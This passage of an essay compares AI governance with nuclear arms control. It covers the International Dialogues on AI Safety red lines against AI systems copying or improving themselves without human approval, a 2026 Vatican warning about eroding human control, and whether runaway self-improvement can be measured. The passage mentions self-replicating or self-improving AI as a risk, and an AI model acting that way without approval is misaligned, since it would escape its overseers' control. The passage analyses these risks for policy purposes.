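AI scientists have also tried to agree on limits across borders, as the Pugwash scientists did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western specialists, including Bengio and Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

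This limit is close to what the company employees wanted in 2026, when they asked for tools to pace automated AI research. The scientists could say what counts as self-improvement, which is a technical question. Checking whether a person had really approved each step would require access to company records, which the participants had no power to promise on behalf of their countries.

An assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026, and more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome on the 16th. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports the assembly's warning that combining the two technologies was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The assembly also urged leaders to halt both arms races and the public to mobilise. The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which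 Rabinowitch co-founded after drafting the Franck Report.

The warning about human control is partly a factual claim about how armed forces use AI in nuclear command. Governments keep most of the relevant facts secret, and winning a Nobel Prize does not give anyone access to them. The laureates could draw attention to the question and state a moral position, as many of Pauling's 11,000 petitioners had, but officials would need other advisers to find out how much control people have lost.

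### Where the nuclear comparison helps and misleads

Several signers of the July letter compared AI with nuclear physics. Will Yager of Anthropic mentioned splitting the atom, and Gao likened AI systems that build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction.

Gao's comparison helps show what the researchers do not yet know. In a chain reaction, each fission causes an average number of further fissions. If that number is 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations, while at 0.99 it dies out. Physicists in Chicago could measure how close this number was to 1 as they built their reactor. For AI research, the corresponding number would be how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, but researchers have no agreed way of measuring it. The July letter said that the acceleration was hard to predict. A government that asks AI researchers whether a runaway process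 is near should expect a much less exact answer than a physicist could give about a reactor.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find one similarity that matters for arms control. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs: enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons, and advanced computer chips for AI. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Advisers on AI can therefore ask at which stage a violation would first become visible, as the consultants of 1946 did about uranium mining.

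The similarity ends once somebody has built the system. A model is a file that people can copy, and removing the safeguards from a published one is cheap. Klyman and Piliero also count far more builders, with firms producing 51 notable models in 2023 and governments producing two. A limit on AI would have to bind companies in several countries, so advice given in confidence to one president would reach only some of the people who decide.

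Their other main contrast, that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military uses and AI does not, is less convincing. Nuclear technology had no clear line in 1946, when the consultants gave up on simple inspection partly because a power reactor can also make plutonium. Governments and engineers had to create much of the line later, through safeguards and the choice of reactors and fuel. Civil and military uses of AI may still be harder to separate, since the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison.

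The comparison is probably most misleading about agreement among experts. In 1945 Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller disagreed over what to do with the bomb but not over whether it would destroy a city. AI researchers still disagree about whether their technology could kill large numbers of people by itself. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Officials in 1946 could read surveys of the damage to both cities, but officials taking advice on AI have to decide how much to do based on forecasts.
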